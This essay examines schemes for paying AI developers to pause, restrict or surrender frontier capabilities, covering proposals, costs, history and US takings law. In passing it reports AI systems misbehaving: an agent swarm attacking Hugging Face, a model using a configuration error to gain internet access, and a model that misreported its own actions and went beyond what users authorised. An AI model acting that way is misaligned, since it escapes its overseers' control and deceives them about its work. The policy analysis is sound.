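# Paying AI developers to pause, restrict or give up frontier capabilities

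## What would be paid for: pausing, restricting and surrendering AI capabilities

Compensated restraint in artificial intelligence means paying the companies that build the most capable AI systems to stop training for a time, to limit what a finished system may do, or to hand it over or destroy it. The payer would be a government, a treaty body or a group of rival firms. Older schemes similarly pay fishing crews to scrap their boats or gun owners to hand in their guns. For AI, the idea has so far only been sketched, and nobody seems to have published a full scheme with a named payer, a price and a list of what the developer must give up.

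A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A capability is something a model can do to a measured standard, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system without human help. Specifying what would be paid for is difficult because a capability is separate from the files, chips and know-how that produce it, and a payer can acquire some of those without removing the capability.

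### How a developer turns chips into revenue

A developer starts with compute (chips and time on them), data, and staff who know how to combine the two. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that this stage alone can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. The developer then trains the model further, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some of the model's responses over others. The model then goes through safety tests inside and outside the company.

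Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Customers never get direct access to them. Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* explains that people who use Claude reach a service that Anthropic controls, whereas someone with a copy of the weights could run the model on other machines. The service brings in revenue through subscriptions and fees from businesses that build the model into their own software.

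Amodei told the same interviewer that much of the progress comes down to dull technical work, and that a model's character can shift unpredictably from one version to the next. So making a frontier model probably depends in good part on the experience of the people who made the last one. A payer can lock up chips and have files deleted, but it cannot take away that experience.

The Information put Anthropic's spending on training and running models at over $10 billion. What restraint costs a developer depends on the stage at which it applies. A developer that stops a training run keeps its current sales but loses months of income from the next model. It also goes on paying for chips and staff, though it can usually find other work for both. A limit on sales reduces income sooner, because the developer has already paid for the model and now earns less from it. If the developer destroys the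 weights, it loses both the sales and the money it spent on the run.

A pause could also shrink a developer's lead over rivals, which may be what developers mind losing most. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Each week of delay may also mean more lost progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week pause that stopped all such improvement would forgo about as much progress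 as a twelve-week pause would have a year before.

### Pause, restriction, surrender, retirement

A pause is a temporary halt to training or research. A restriction is a lasting limit on the use, sale or improvement of a capability that the developer keeps. In a surrender, the developer gives up the capability by handing it to someone else or destroying it. If nobody uses it afterwards, the surrender is also a retirement. Real cases can be hard to classify under these definitions.

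A pause, such as a six-week delay to a training run, is the easiest case. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Its current models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), and small-scale internal research continued, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). No capability is lost, because the delayed model does not exist yet. A payer would be buying time, and only in the part of the work that the contract names. A company that halts pretraining can use the same chips for reinforcement learning on a model it already has.

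Shelving a finished model is harder to classify. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that the company would keep the underlying model for more reinforcement learning, towards later versions of GPT-6. The shelving comes closest to a restriction on sale. It was not a surrender, because OpenAI kept the model, or a pause, because it did not itself halt any training. The restriction is weak, because improvement goes on and a successor may bring the same capability to market some months later. A payer who had bought "no release of GPT-6.1 Astra" would have kept only that version off the market. To restrict the capability itself, the contract would have to name it, set a test for it, and cover any later model that passes the test.

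Selling a model with its cyber abilities blocked is a more familiar kind of restriction. OpenAI concluded that Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would sell the model widely but at first let only a group of testers use it for the most advanced cyber work. OpenAI still has the full capability, because the block does not remove it from the weights. The block is also imperfect: when OpenAI tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters sit behind the model, so not all of the remaining 8.5% would succeed in practice. OpenAI also planned from the start to widen access to more people doing defensive work.

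In the fourth case, which is hypothetical, a developer deletes the weights but keeps the team and the training method. This is less drastic than it looks, because the developer can use the same staff, data, code and chips to train another model that passes the same test. It loses some months and the price of a second training run, which may be cheaper if methods have improved. In effect, the payer has bought a pause. To surrender the capability, the developer would also have to give up the means of repeating the work or bind itself not to use them. Retirement further requires that no equivalent model be in use anywhere else, which a single developer cannot promise.

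### Other ways public money reaches an AI company

A compensation scheme is easy to confuse with other policies that move public money to AI companies or their owners, but it differs in what the payer gets. A bailout keeps a failing company in business, usually so that it can carry on with what it was doing, whereas compensation pays a company, healthy or failing, to stop.

If a government nationalises a developer to run its models, the owners lose the capability and may be paid for it, so strictly speaking they have surrendered it. But the government keeps using the capability, possibly in more dangerous ways. If it instead bought the models and switched them off, the purchase would be a compensation scheme, whatever the government called it.

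A public equity stake is almost counterproductive as a way to get developers to hold back capabilities, because the state pays for a share of future profits and then has its own reason to want the models sold. A research subsidy pays for additional work, such as safety work, and the developer can accept it while training at full speed.

Some payments would fall on the border between subsidizing safety and paying for restraint. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run models rather than train them). If a government covered that cost and OpenAI could train as it liked while the monitors ran, the payment would be a safety subsidy. If OpenAI also had to hold back a training run, and return the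 money if it started one, the government would be paying for restraint.

### What developers gave up without payment in 2026

Any payment scheme would start from what developers already do unpaid, which in 2026 was a fair amount. The examples below were all voluntary, unlike the government-ordered suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5, and there is no sign that anyone paid for them.

In February Anthropic removed a clause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls, according to Firstpost. Around the same time, however, the company was holding back the release of a strong model, Mythos. Amodei wrote on X in October that the wait, from February to June, had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New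 Ticker*, a blog post otherwise hostile to him.

The larger halts followed an accident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then halted reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned RL run until 28 August. A few smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development once it suspected how good the model was at hacking, and voluntarily told the US administration so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training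 and work on customer products continued throughout.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts consulted by Fortune estimated that the compute used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and it does not include the lost time.

After three incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier part of their reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had resumed by the start of September. Some in the industry credited both companies' pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that both had endorsed, according to Fortune (2026). The companies themselves cited the incidents. The same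 article quotes a popular commentator known as Roon asking for the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after using other agents to attack its own defences and repairing the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). During the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misreported its own actions in some tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said of the decision that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic launched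 a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and promised to extend it if the company's safety and security work was not good enough by January. Mynavi News reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use any model that advances the frontier in research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Safety and security research is exempt. Three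 days after the essay, Rojas still said pretraining would start in January.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches expands on this complaint, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But the same post contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the risk section of the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A delay very likely occurred, but nobody outside the company can check whether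 it happened for the reason given.

The stock market also does not help much in judging what the delay cost. After OpenAI's August pause, Heath (2026) guessed in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that investors would have reacted strongly if a listed company had done the same. Anthropic, listed since 19 November, provided a rough test, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay. This does not show that investors like pauses, because they could already have read about the delay in the prospectus and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

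### What would money add?

If developers will stop for two or six weeks at their own expense, paying them for those weeks buys no extra restraint. Economists call this a lack of additionality. A sensible scheme would pay only for restraint beyond what developers choose for themselves, and the events of 2026 give a rough idea of how far they will go without payment.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. Anthropic's own trial waiting period is 14 days. He describes the trial as a first step, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the gap is about the best available indication of how much competition reduces restraint.

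Unpaid restraint by one company also doesn't bind its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is weak evidence from a partisan site, reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run. No developer surrendered anything in these cases. OpenAI kept the model it shelved, and every halt to training was expected to be temporary. Money might plausibly buy longer halts, wider participation, or a contract that a company could not drop as Anthropic dropped its pledge in February.

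Lost revenue may not be the main thing holding developers back, though. Amodei calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" for reasons other than money: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, illustrated the logic with made-up numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make the world worse, and paying it to stop would not change either probability. A payment that also stopped the other developers would change the odds, so whether money can help much depends largely on how many developers accept it and who can offer it to all of them.

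## The proposals so far, and who would pay whom

The proposals published so far differ most in who would pay whom. Some would have a government pay companies to stop. Others would let developers keep earning by moving their chips from research to serving paying customers, and several would make developers pay the public. None has a formula for what a developer should receive for stopping. Nobody seems to have proposed that a treaty body or a group of rival firms pay.

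### The state pays the companies

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, comes closest to proposing a straightforward purchase. In April 2026 he suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies involved and run a buyback for chips that nobody had accounted for, perhaps paying well above the usual price for those chips. This is conceivable because the industry is so concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, with lenses from Zeiss in Germany.

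The premium makes some sense. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for power and cooling, so its owner has little choice but to accept a deal. Somebody with a few hundred chips in a warehouse could avoid declaring them, so they need an incentive to come forward. But Krueger gives no price for the buyouts. He does not say how much of TSMC governments would buy, given that it also makes chips for phones and laptops, or which governments would pay. He hopes for an agreement that starts with the United States and China, but TSMC, ASML and Zeiss are based in neither country. It is also unclear whether frontier developers would be paid anything, even though a company like Anthropic could not run its models at scale without chips.

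Even a generous buyback would miss some chips, and those would then matter more. A secret project with 100,000 chips has little advantage while everyone is building data centres, but it could be decisive if everyone else had dismantled theirs.

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders argue that frontier models lose their value within months, that Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away, and that OpenAI and Anthropic may never earn a lasting profit. They propose that, if investors come to agree, the US government should take over both companies and run the research side like a national laboratory and the data centres like electricity or water utilities.

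Schneier and Sanders rule out a "golden parachute" for executives or investors, and would bring researchers' pay into line with civil servants'. They don't name a purchase price, perhaps because they think shares in a company that the markets had rejected would be worth very little. They also don't discuss the claims that a failed company's lenders would still have.

This is a badly timed way to buy restraint, because a developer's shares are likely to be cheapest when its models disappoint and most expensive when it is about to build something dangerous. The financial worry was reasonable. *After the AI Crash*, a policy paper from March about the same kind of collapse, compared an estimated $2 trillion in needed annual revenues with the 2025 revenues of OpenAI ($13 billion) and Anthropic ($4 billion). But by the end of November Anthropic was a listed company with a rising share price, so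 the trigger for a takeover looked some way off. The takeover would not retire any capability either. Schneier and Sanders want the public laboratories to keep producing models, although they would limit training to what the public benefit justifies.

### Payment in customers

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, would let developers earn their compensation from customers. Under the main option in its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a developer would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and another 25% on safety research, with the code and results published. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The US government would impose these shares by law, and auditors inside the companies would check them.

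A pause is the same rule with the customer minimum set at 100%. The developer can still earn revenue by selling access to its existing models, but it has no compute left for training, and any chips that customers don't use must stand idle.

The group is confident that strict limits should begin around the point it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median guesses for that date range from 2027 to 2030. Some would start strict limits immediately, while others think doing so would be neutral or slightly beneficial.

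Selling to customers can help research, which is a problem for the scheme. A developer could have an outside company use its models to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' use of the models. The publication rule discourages companies from spending their safety share on capability research, because a company that did so would bear the whole cost of the chips and give the results to all its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused it, and raise it later. Companies could also donate that compute to outside non-profits, in which case the developers would be paying somebody else. The group mentions subsidies only in a list of possible mechanisms and gives no amount.

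By November the group had simplified the idea. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and then cap the share that goes to capability research. In its example, a developer cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Other research and the filters that check for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

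They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They expect that a year's delay would be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

Whether the extra sales would compensate a developer depends on demand. In the example, customers receive 2.7 times as much compute as before. A single developer could probably sell that much. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. If every frontier developer nearly tripled its supply in the same few months, prices would fall, perhaps enough to wipe out the gain. Investors have also paid for the prospect of much better models, and selling more of the current ones does not replace that. The rule probably makes restraint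 much cheaper for developers without covering the whole cost.

### Customers or research?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models where a developer's safety compute should come from during an AI takeoff. The takeoff starts at Automated Coder and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as defined in the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). At full speed, the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

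In Gan's baseline, capability F advances at the pace

φ(F) × (xK)^½

where x is the share of compute in capability research and K is the total, which doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) reflects the help that a more capable model gives to researchers. Because of the square root, halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71%, rather than to half.

On this basis, the August proposal's cut in the research share from 50% to 5% would slow progress at any given capability and date to about 32% of its original pace. Growth in total compute would partly offset this, so the takeoff would lengthen from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which would reduce the 33 months to about 28. Gan's scenario allows a delay of at most 12 months, because a rival might overtake. The delay would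 be about 15 months by the first estimate, which exceeds that limit, and about 10 by the second.

Gan then compares taking more compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. The first option reduces customers' service now without delaying new models. The second gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each dangerous level, but the world also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for the finished technology.

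Whether research should give up compute for safety work, or only customers should, depends on what happens to the research chips when the takeoff ends. If customers can use all of them immediately, their share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%. They then lose a lot with every month of delay, and lose less if the safety compute comes from their share and the takeoff finishes on schedule. If the chips are no use to customers, their share stays at 45%, they lose little from delay, and research should give up compute too. In the baseline, the answer changes at a customer share of 63.5%. Anthropic's filing lends some support to both cases, since it describes the company's compute as one interchangeable pool but also warns that some leased equipment may not suit its needs.

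A developer that already spends heavily on research can cut it with less delay. Above a research share of about 64%, research is the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use every chip freed by cutting it. Gan reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from research. This conclusion may be slightly hasty, because not all compute outside paying customers goes to capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, 81% of compute is outside paying customers and 64% goes to capability research, which would put that developer at Gan's threshold.

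The answer also depends on how much customers have already lost. In the main results, customers can lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the takeoff. If they can lose 34.5%, the threshold rises to 106.5%. A share cannot exceed 100%, so research is then always the cheaper source.

In the model, moving customers' compute to safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan calls these figures a conditional scenario built from risk judgments. They also start from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so they are not independent evidence for its proposals.

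Gan measures cost by the services customers lose and leaves out developers' profits, which is the main limitation for setting compensation. The model may help a government decide which use of compute to restrict, but not how much the owners should be paid.

### What "incentivizing" means

A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, the government should respond by "incentivizing the re-allocation of resources" towards customers, safety research and defences against misuse. This seems at first to mean offering developers money. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also uses the word "incentivizing" in a shorter version of the recommendation.

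The paper comes closest to proposing a payment when it suggests that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, could sign contracts with developers that include compute subsidies for their safety teams. CAISI would also write guidelines for moving researchers and chips, with plans to keep the companies commercially viable. The paper calls for CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone reportedly spends on training and running models, so any serious payment would need another budget. "Incentivizing" could equally mean a tax or a threat. The paper calls for preparations to start now, but it does not argue that the automation of AI research already justifies the reallocation itself.

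### The companies pay the public

The most developed plan for slowing AI is probably Plan A, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces the plan and assumes that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The plan would slow research, force developers to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

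Under Plan A, money would flow mostly away from the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, described a cap on compute with tradable permits in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In Buteau's summary, governments auction permits for automation and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. The podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* puts this dividend at $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. These sums are plausible only under the plan's economic model, in which average wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), governments simply order chip makers to supply licensed customers.

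A permit system could also pay developers. If governments gave existing companies the first permits for free, a company that stopped training could sell its permits to one that continued. If governments auctioned the permits, that money would go to the public instead. Someone therefore has to decide who owns the permits at the start, even if the market sets their price. One reader of the announcement asked why the government in the scenario doesn't just take over the companies, since they are so unpopular and it has the legal powers to do so.

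Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) would transfer 50% of the companies' equity to a public fund. OpenAI itself reportedly suggested a public stake of 5%. Neither proposal requires a developer to give up any capability. The public would pay nothing for the shares, though it is a legal question whether such a transfer is a taking, for which the US government must pay. A transfer would, however, reduce what private owners could claim for a later pause. If a pause cost a developer $10 billion in value, a fund with half the shares would bear $5 billion of the loss, and private owners could claim only for the other $5 billion. With a 5% stake, the fund would bear $0.5 billion. But the fund, like any public shareholder, might oppose the pause.

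In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt, proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers of superintelligence would pay in advance, in proportion to the risk they create. He argues that people may gamble with their own lives but must compensate anyone else they put at risk, and he believes these developers put everybody at risk. Ordinary liability can't deal with this, he argues, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an apocalypse.

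This comes closer to a price formula than anything else here, although the developer would pay the public. The result depends almost entirely on one disputed number, the probability that the AI kills everyone. For illustration, if each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, a 1% chance of killing everyone would cost $80 trillion. No company could pay that, so the insurance would amount to a ban. At a one-in-a-million chance, the bill would be $8 billion, which a large developer might be able to pay.

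| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays | What the companies give up | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | International agreement | Governments, not named | Chip factories and chips | Blank, apart from a possible premium on hidden chips |
| Schneier and Sanders | Investors reject the companies | US government | Ownership, while the models stay in use | Blank |
| AI Futures Project, August | Automated Coder, or sooner | Customers, through extra sales | All but about 5% of compute for capability research | What customers will pay |
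| Larsen and Dean | A start date, such as January 2027 | Customers, through extra sales | Capability research above a cap, such as 15% | What customers will pay |
| Institute for Progress | A danger threshold, not yet set | Blank | The riskiest automated research | Blank |
| Plan A | US–Chinese agreement | Developers pay citizens | Growth without a permit | Permit auction |
| S. 4825 | Passage of the Act | Shareholders | 50% of equity | Fixed share, no payment in return |
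| 5% public stake | Blank | Shareholders | 5% of equity | Fixed share, no payment in return |
| Soares | Work that endangers everyone | Developers pay everyone | Nothing, if they can afford the premium | Chance of catastrophe times the harm |

### Do the owners deserve to be paid?

Suppose a government orders every frontier developer to stop training. One argument for paying them is that a halt makes everybody safer while its cost falls on the shareholders of a few companies, and that people who share a benefit should share its cost. The weak point is that some of the shareholders' lost profits would have come from putting other people at risk free of charge. If developers had been paying Soares's premium all along, there would be less profit to replace, and possibly none.

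Owners can also argue that they relied on the law, because they invested when training was legal and could not have known that this would change. They can add that a state that wipes out lawful investments without paying treats those investors unfairly and scares off later ones. The claim that they could not have known is doubtful, since developers have been warning about their own technology for years and Anthropic disclosed a training delay in the risk section of its prospectus. Anyone who bought the shares after reading it had the chance to pay less because of that risk. Even if the argument works, it supports refunding what investors spent rather than paying them the profits they hoped for.

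A more practical argument for payment is that owners can delay a law by lobbying and going to court, and the delay may be dangerous enough to justify paying them to avoid it, whether or not they deserve the money. The argument is stronger the more the owners can obstruct. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose limits today with essentially no preparation. If so, the cooperation of American developers is worth little. Chinese developers' cooperation is worth more, because the US government can't give them orders. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so Chinese cooperation would become very valuable within that year.

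One objection to paying developers is that nobody is owed money for ceasing to endanger others. A factory that has to stop poisoning a river cannot bill the town for its lost profits. Applied to AI, the argument depends on three premises: that frontier training puts other people in serious danger without their agreement, that nobody has a right to do this, and that people are owed compensation only for losing something they had a right to.

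The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Societies let people impose small risks on each other, for instance by driving, so the size of this risk matters. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, full-speed development has a 75% chance of leading to AI takeover. The Institute for Progress finds the risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. If the risk were anything like 75%, paying developers for their lost profits would be absurd. If it were one in a million, a ban would look more like ordinary economic regulation, and the owners' complaint would deserve more consideration. They would also have a better claim to compensation for any harmless business that a scheme closed along with the dangerous work, such as a service that answers tax questions.

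Payment may also reward the most reckless developers. If the price depends on what a developer gives up, the company closest to a dangerous capability receives the most, and one that has already held back receives less. Google reportedly released four frontier models in the weeks when Anthropic was delaying its training run, so if a government had started paying for halts in December, Google would have had more left to sell. The government could reduce this unfairness by measuring from an earlier date or paying a flat rate. But the prospect of payment also creates moral hazard, because a developer has less to lose by building something dangerous if it expects to be paid to give it up.

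Britain's payment to slave owners is a hard test of these arguments. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and gave £20 million to the owners of roughly 800,000 people. The Treasury later put this at 40% of the national budget. The enslaved people got no money, and most of them had to go on working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838. Commissioners valued people by average sale prices in each colony between 1822 and 1830, then scaled the awards down to fit the £20 million, which was less than half the total valuation.

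The argument from shared costs gives little support for paying the slave owners. They were not making a sacrifice for the public, because they had no right to what they gave up. They had relied on the law, which had protected this property for generations. If that did not make them deserve payment, then relying on the law is not enough by itself. Paying for consent did work, at least in the sense that the Act passed. The government first offered a £15 million loan, which the owners' allies in Parliament got changed to a £20 million grant. American abolitionists declared the same year that any compensation belonged to the enslaved.

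The 1833 case resembles AI in having a small group of owners with political influence, a legal business, and harm to people who had no part in the bargain. But slavery was a certain and terrible wrong to every one of its victims. Frontier training may never kill anybody, and its products help a lot of people, so the objection to paying is weaker for AI. The payer also gets less for its money with AI, because a developer that deletes a model can train another, whereas former owners could not lawfully re-enslave the people Parliament had freed. The 1833 case suggests to me that payment to AI developers is easier to defend as the price of a quick agreement than as a debt to the owners, and that the people at risk should also have a claim on the money.

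### Where the money would come from

Britain borrowed most of the £20 million, and taxpayers did not finish paying off the debt until 2015. Some of those taxpayers were descendants of the enslaved people Britain had failed to compensate. Governments could quickly fund an AI buyout in the same way, but the public would be paying to remove a danger it had not created.

The United States bought out its tobacco quotas with money from another source, a levy on manufacturers and importers of tobacco products. Since 1938 federal quotas had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, and the right to sell had become a valuable asset. A 2004 law abolished the quotas and paid quota owners $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound, based on their 2002 quotas, in instalments over ten years. The total came to roughly $10 billion. The levy was based on market share, and cigarette makers paid over 95% of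 it.

The tobacco buyout paid farmers to give up their quotas and a guaranteed price, not to stop growing tobacco. Afterwards, anybody could grow as much as they liked. The quotas were also easier to price than AI capabilities would be, because the government had already defined them in pounds of tobacco. Frontier developers hold no such quota, but if governments issued compute permits along the lines of Plan A, a government could buy the permits back at a set price per unit.

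A levy would also work differently for AI because frontier developers would be paying each other, whereas cigarette makers were paying farmers. Suppose three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of sales, and each receives $10 billion for halting its research. If they split the $30 billion bill by market share, they pay $15 billion, $9 billion and $6 billion. The largest seller ends up $5 billion worse off, and the others gain $1 billion and $4 billion. With no outside money, the group still bears the full cost of the halt. Opponents of compensation may want exactly that, but it won't persuade the largest developer to agree. If only one company stopped, its rivals would gain its customers and might be glad to pay, which raises questions of competition law.

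A tax on AI chips would collect money from other chip buyers as well as frontier developers. Gan mentions that another economist, Jones, asked in 2025 whether such a tax should fund safety research, and the same revenue could in principle pay for restraint. The tax would also discourage large training runs. But a scheme that stopped frontier training would probably reduce chip sales, leaving less revenue for later payments, whereas the tobacco levy could last ten years because people kept buying cigarettes.

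## When the law requires payment, and when it forbids it

A government that orders a developer to stop may be legally required to pay compensation. In the United States, this duty comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. No court has yet decided how the clause applies to halting an AI model. Older cases about raisins, breweries and gold mines give a fair idea of what a judge would consider, and they favour developers less than one might expect.

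### Are weights and training methods property?

A developer needs a property interest to bring a takings claim, and model weights fit badly into most kinds of intellectual property. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover specific inventions, whereas most AI progress comes from better data, more compute and accumulated know-how, as Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026). That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

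In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property under the clause. Monsanto had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. The Court said this could be a taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, because the law promised secrecy during that period. An AI developer's weights and written training methods would very probably qualify as trade secrets. The general skill of its staff would not, since employees can take it to their next job.

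Trade secret law mainly protects the power to exclude others from information. Publication destroys that power, which is why tobacco companies won Philip Morris v. Reilly in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have revealed their ingredients. In the nearest AI case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. A judge refused in March to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret, and xAI appealed.

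A developer ordered to pause training keeps its secrets and loses only the freedom to use them for a while, so its position is closer to that of a landowner temporarily barred from building.

### Seizure or regulation?

Owners nearly always win compensation claims when the government physically takes their goods. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), federal rules required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% of it in one year. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a taking, just as seizing land would be. It accepted that a cap on production might cost growers as much without being a seizure. So a government would probably have to pay for confiscating 30% of a developer's chips, but probably not for forbidding the developer to use 30% of its chips for training.

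The law on when the government must pay can look arbitrary. In 1943 the US government took possession of a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later required it to cover some of the company's operating losses. In 1942 the War Production Board had closed the country's nonessential gold mines to free miners for more useful work. Those mines stayed shut until 1945, but in 1958 the Court held that their owners were owed nothing, because the government had never taken possession of them. The gold mines are a good comparison for a halt to AI training, since the owners had a lawful business and had done nothing wrong. But the mines were closed during a world war, and a court might be less willing to excuse the government from paying in peacetime.

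When a regulation stops short of seizing land but leaves it with no economic use, the government must usually pay the owner. Otherwise, courts apply a test from Penn Central v. New York City (1978), in which the city had blocked an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested, and how closely the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure. Owners usually lose, as Penn Central did. The owner of a Los Angeles brickyard also lost in 1915, although a local ban had cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000.

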